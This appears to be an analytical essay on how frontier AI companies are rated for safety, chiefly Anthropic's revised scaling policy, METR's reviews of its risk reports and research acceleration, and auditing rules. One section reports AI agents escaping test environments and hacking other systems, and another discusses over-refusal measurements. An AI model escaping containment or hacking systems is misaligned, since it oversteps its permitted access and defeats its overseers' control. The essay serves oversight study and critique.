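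One explanation is that developers know how to train a model to refuse but not how to make it honest, which would be a knowledge gap. Another is that customers and journalists notice a model that helps someone build a bomb sooner than one that exaggerates its results, so companies focus on training refusals. OpenAI's low rates of cheating give some support to the second explanation, because they suggest that a developer can greatly reduce at least this behaviour. But Gray Swan's 25 scenarios can't show whether OpenAI's models would behave well in situations nobody has thought to test.

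### Safeguards that competitors already run

Results like FAR.AI's are more direct evidence of an adoption gap than anything in a framework. When two models face the same attacks and only one fails, someone evidently knows how to stop those attacks. FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class with an existing defence, that developers have publicly described these defences, and that other companies already use them. It has turned the defences into a minimum standard, which resembles SaferAI's peer ceiling but is based on measures already in use rather than promises.

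The HELM Safety results show little sign that stronger safeguards annoy honest users, which is the usual excuse for weak ones. OpenAI and xAI both scored 0.97 on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, but on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, OpenAI scored 0.98 and xAI 0.40. XSTest is too easy to settle the matter, and stronger safeguards may still frustrate a biologist with an unusual but legitimate question. The Artificial Analysis index uses paired requests, which makes it a better test for this problem.

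Calling these safeguards "known" may also overstate how easily competitors could adopt them. FAR.AI says that the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment, and a public description of a filter doesn't include the data and experience needed to make it work. A small company could reasonably say that it can't afford this, but Google has the money and the researchers, and it signed the Seoul commitments. Its safeguards were easy to break in July, which looks like a matter of priorities, though Google may also have been slow to finish work already under way.

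Developers of open models can't rely on filters, because users can remove them, so they can't do part of what Anthropic and OpenAI do unless they stop releasing weights. They can train their models to refuse, and Arena's results suggest that some developers do this far better than others.

The leaders' safeguards have limits too. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, experts broke through the better-defended system, though it took them 40 times as much effort. A company that copied the best safeguards now in use would stop many casual attackers from misusing its models, but keeping out determined experts would require defences not yet found in any model in these tests.

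## Anthropic, the top-rated company, under closer inspection

Anthropic came first in all three safety ratings, with a C+ in the latest AI Safety Index, and outside testers found its models among the hardest to misuse. In 2026 it withdrew its best-known safety promise and let evaluators study internal data that raters never see. These two actions reveal more about how meaningful the top grade is than another rating would.

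### A policy without a pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, groups safeguards into packages called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the policy's pause commitment.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do together.

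| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No commitment to pause |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Theft of model weights by governments | Stronger security at a later threshold | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Models that automate AI research | A written case that the remaining risk is acceptable | Work towards goals that are not binding |
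| Reporting | A system card for each model | Also a risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters on dangerous requests, limits on access and protection of the weights, but dropped its promise to add stronger ones later. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the highest level of security is not currently possible, which would make its absence a knowledge gap. But Anthropic also stopped promising the level below that, where the obstacle seems to be cost.

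In return, Anthropic mainly offered the risk reports. A system card describes one model, while a risk report has to assess the danger from all the models Anthropic has deployed, plus any internal ones it thinks add significant risk. The section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) defends eight numbered claims, discusses its limitations and includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's model.

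Outside review of these reports is compulsory only if the model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in sensitive fields, and Anthropic judges that it has redacted the report significantly. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records a modest improvement in April. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults about the policy, can now request a review and must approve the reviewer.

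The old pause commitment was weaker than many people thought. The original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could therefore have used the exception without withdrawing the promise. Williams and Freund say Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors lagged, but now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

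### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every frontier developer. If it paused alone, it says, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest of the industry. In its view, keeping its promise to pause could then make the world less safe.

The argument depends on Anthropic's presence at the frontier preventing more harm than its own models add. Outsiders have no way to measure this, and it is a convenient belief for a company that makes its money by staying at the frontier. It could still be true, since Anthropic's framework was the first and other companies copied it.

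Anthropic also says that the old rules gave it a reason to deceive itself. Its staff had an incentive to conclude that a model had not reached a threshold, because declaring that it had would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably as they studied it. They think Anthropic would probably never have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny, perhaps even from regulators, whereas admitting in a risk report that the danger is too high probably won't.

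If Anthropic would not have paused, raters had been giving it credit for a promise that had little effect on its conduct. SaferAI's score of 34% for Anthropic predates version 3.0 and includes some of that credit.

Reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index were harsher, saying that Anthropic's revision had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The timing only partly supports this, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Meta retreated from its pause commitment in April 2026, two months after Anthropic, but it may equally have been following Anthropic's example or responding to the same competition.

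### A bad rule, a race or reluctance

Some of the old rules were poor. Anthropic had never clearly defined the safeguards it promised for its more advanced future models, so nobody could have checked whether it kept that promise. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like.

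Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. The timing fits two explanations. Anthropic may have sensibly dropped a rule that depended on a judgment it couldn't make reliably, or it may have wanted to drop the rule because it was about to become burdensome.

Anthropic had changed its rules before. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality work. That is plausible, but the change also made the rule easier to follow.

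Competitive pressure explains the loss of the pause commitment better than bad drafting does. Anthropic could have clarified its definitions and kept the commitment, but it made its stronger safeguards depend on its rivals, while promising a significant effort to match any rival with more effective safeguards at a comparable cost. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a similar account when he resigned in September 2026, saying that the two companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

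But competition doesn't explain everything. Williams and Freund list promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Neither would be much of a burden or do much to help a rival overtake it, so leaving them out looks more like reluctance to bind itself than a response to competition.

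If competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should welcome rules that also bind its rivals, but its record there is mixed. Williams and Freund think its efforts fall short of what its own argument implies it should do, although they acknowledge the difficult political climate. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz judges a leaked Anthropic draft bill to be stronger than a competing proposal in some respects and weaker in others. He does not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

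### What METR could see

Anthropic's risk reports rely on the company's own account of itself, so their value depends partly on whether outsiders can check them. METR has reviewed parts of two.

METR (2026) first examined the February report's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the small sample and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

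A rating that checks whether a company publishes risk assessments would have given Anthropic full credit here. The argument didn't support its conclusion, but someone had to work through it to find that out. A careful reader could find several of the faults without spending months inside the company.

METR's access then grew. Three METR researchers wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) using only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Meanwhile, from 12 August to 29 October, a separate METR team examined how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research.

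*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied staffing data, employee surveys and performance data for released and unreleased models. METR, which called its access unprecedented, also received training metrics and forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to use the unreleased models itself. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the analysis.

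### The pace of research at Anthropic

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before.

The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic also had a slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later acceleration look larger than it was. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

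Anthropic's other figures for acceleration are much higher because they measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. But a researcher who writes code twelve times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere.

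METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress runs at twice the old rate, AI would add 0.8 of the old rate and other causes 0.2. Without AI's help, progress would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be multiplying the speed by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), which is less than a doubling.

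Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since the acceleration is part of the danger, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees compliance with the policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

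### What the August report left out

METR could also compare the public version of the August risk report with a private one. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

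The public sentence was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out most of the uncertainty around it. Given that uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at 2.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the threshold as it stood from July. It requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with the automation of research as a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. The wording supports her more than the 1.7 calculated above might suggest, because the overall pace has to double but AI only has to be a plausible cause. However, METR's baseline may not be the one the policy requires, so the match isn't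 exact.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold when the company said they had not.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for acceleration. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

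Reaching the threshold now has few consequences for Anthropic. A similar threshold in the old policy could have led to expensive safeguards or a pause, but version 3.0 commits the company only to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap. This may have made it easier for Anthropic to admit that it had reached the threshold, as it argued when it changed the rules, but it also means that the admission does less to slow development.

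Readers could not have learned from Anthropic's published documents how much less certain the conclusions in the private report were. But this shouldn't lower Anthropic's rank without similar evidence about its competitors. Evaluators can't find such discrepancies at a company that never lets them in, so a company inspected in depth can look worse than rivals with more to hide.

### "Not a safe AI company"

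*The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, went online on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

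Several of the signatories help run the ratings that put Anthropic first. They include Max Tegmark, founder and chair of the Future of Life Institute; Anthony Aguirre, its president; and David Krueger, who has graded companies for all four editions of the Institute's Index.

The Index compares nine companies with one another, so the top-rated one can still fall short of what the danger requires. Its reviewers gave even Anthropic only a D+ for existential safety. Mowshowitz likewise writes that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

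A company can have the best precautions and still be the most dangerous, because the danger also depends on what it builds. Suppose one company's models would carry 10 units of risk without safeguards, and its precautions remove 60% of that, leaving 4. A competitor with weaker models starts with 3 units and removes only 20%, leaving 2.4. The first company deserves the higher grade for its precautions even though it puts the public at more risk. The Index mostly grades precautions, while the statement is mainly about what Anthropic is building.

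The central charge partly describes Anthropic's own position. Anthropic has written that self-improving AI might increase the risk of people losing control, and METR's findings suggest that the company is moving towards such AI quickly. Anthropic and the signatories disagree about whether it should. Anthropic's published defence, which it also gave for dropping the pause, is that a careful developer does more good at the frontier than behind it. In April it also clarified that its policy leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. The signatories can reasonably answer that this does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

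Other charges are weaker or harder to settle. The signatories say that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety pledges, but it published version 3.0 with a long explanation and logged its earlier changes. A fairer complaint is that it let people believe for years that the pause commitment was firmer than the text allowed. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

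The coalition is impressively broad, but its signatories don't necessarily share a standard of safety. They include people who want to stop the development of superintelligence and people who want to build AI as fast as possible. One co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has made almost the opposite of the statement's central complaint. She says Anthropic has always focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the harm that today's chatbots do.

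### Agents that left their test environments

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. A test environment is a set of computers, isolated to some degree from the outside world, where a developer can watch what a model does. METR has investigated the agents' behaviour in OpenAI's case, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

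These are the two highest-ranked companies in the Index, and their models did very well on refusal tests, which don't measure this kind of danger.

The disclosures can't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI contain their models worse than other companies do, because companies that run fewer tests or keep quiet about their accidents would disclose nothing. A rating that marked Anthropic and OpenAI down just for reporting the incidents would encourage others to stay silent. Keeping a test computer off the internet is an old precaution, so failing to do so could be an adoption gap. But realistic tests may require some connection to other systems, and perhaps nobody yet knows how to make that connection safe for a very capable agent.

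### How far new rules let auditors in

Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires some disclosure, but it doesn't generally require companies to let an independent auditor inspect their practices. Large developers have to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, including how far they involved outside evaluators. They also have to give state officials, though not the public, regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

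SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. That gives the state a reason to compare public documents with private ones, as METR did. The August report would probably be weak grounds for a fine, since Anthropic's public claim agreed with its private best estimate.

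The fines for breaking a safety framework may also not apply to some of a company's best-known promises. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so it can probably revise its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing those duties.

The European Union's code of practice comes closer to inspection. Signatories have to give the AI Office a detailed safety report on each of their most capable models, while the public may get only a summary. They also have to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. The evaluators must have enough access to test properly. Their tests would show how a model behaves, but not necessarily whether a risk officer can overrule the chief executive or whether the company protects staff who complain. Under the AI Act itself,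 the European Commission can also demand documents and evaluate models directly.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported after a White House announcement on 3 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know exactly what the standards require.

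METR's experience suggests checking whether the contracts let auditors disclose redactions. METR's agreement with Anthropic let it say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing evidence. An auditor without that right could publish a favourable verdict, and readers would not know what it had left out. Although METR had that right, outsiders still can't examine most of the evidence it relied on. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could put the full evidence before lawmakers without giving it to competitors.
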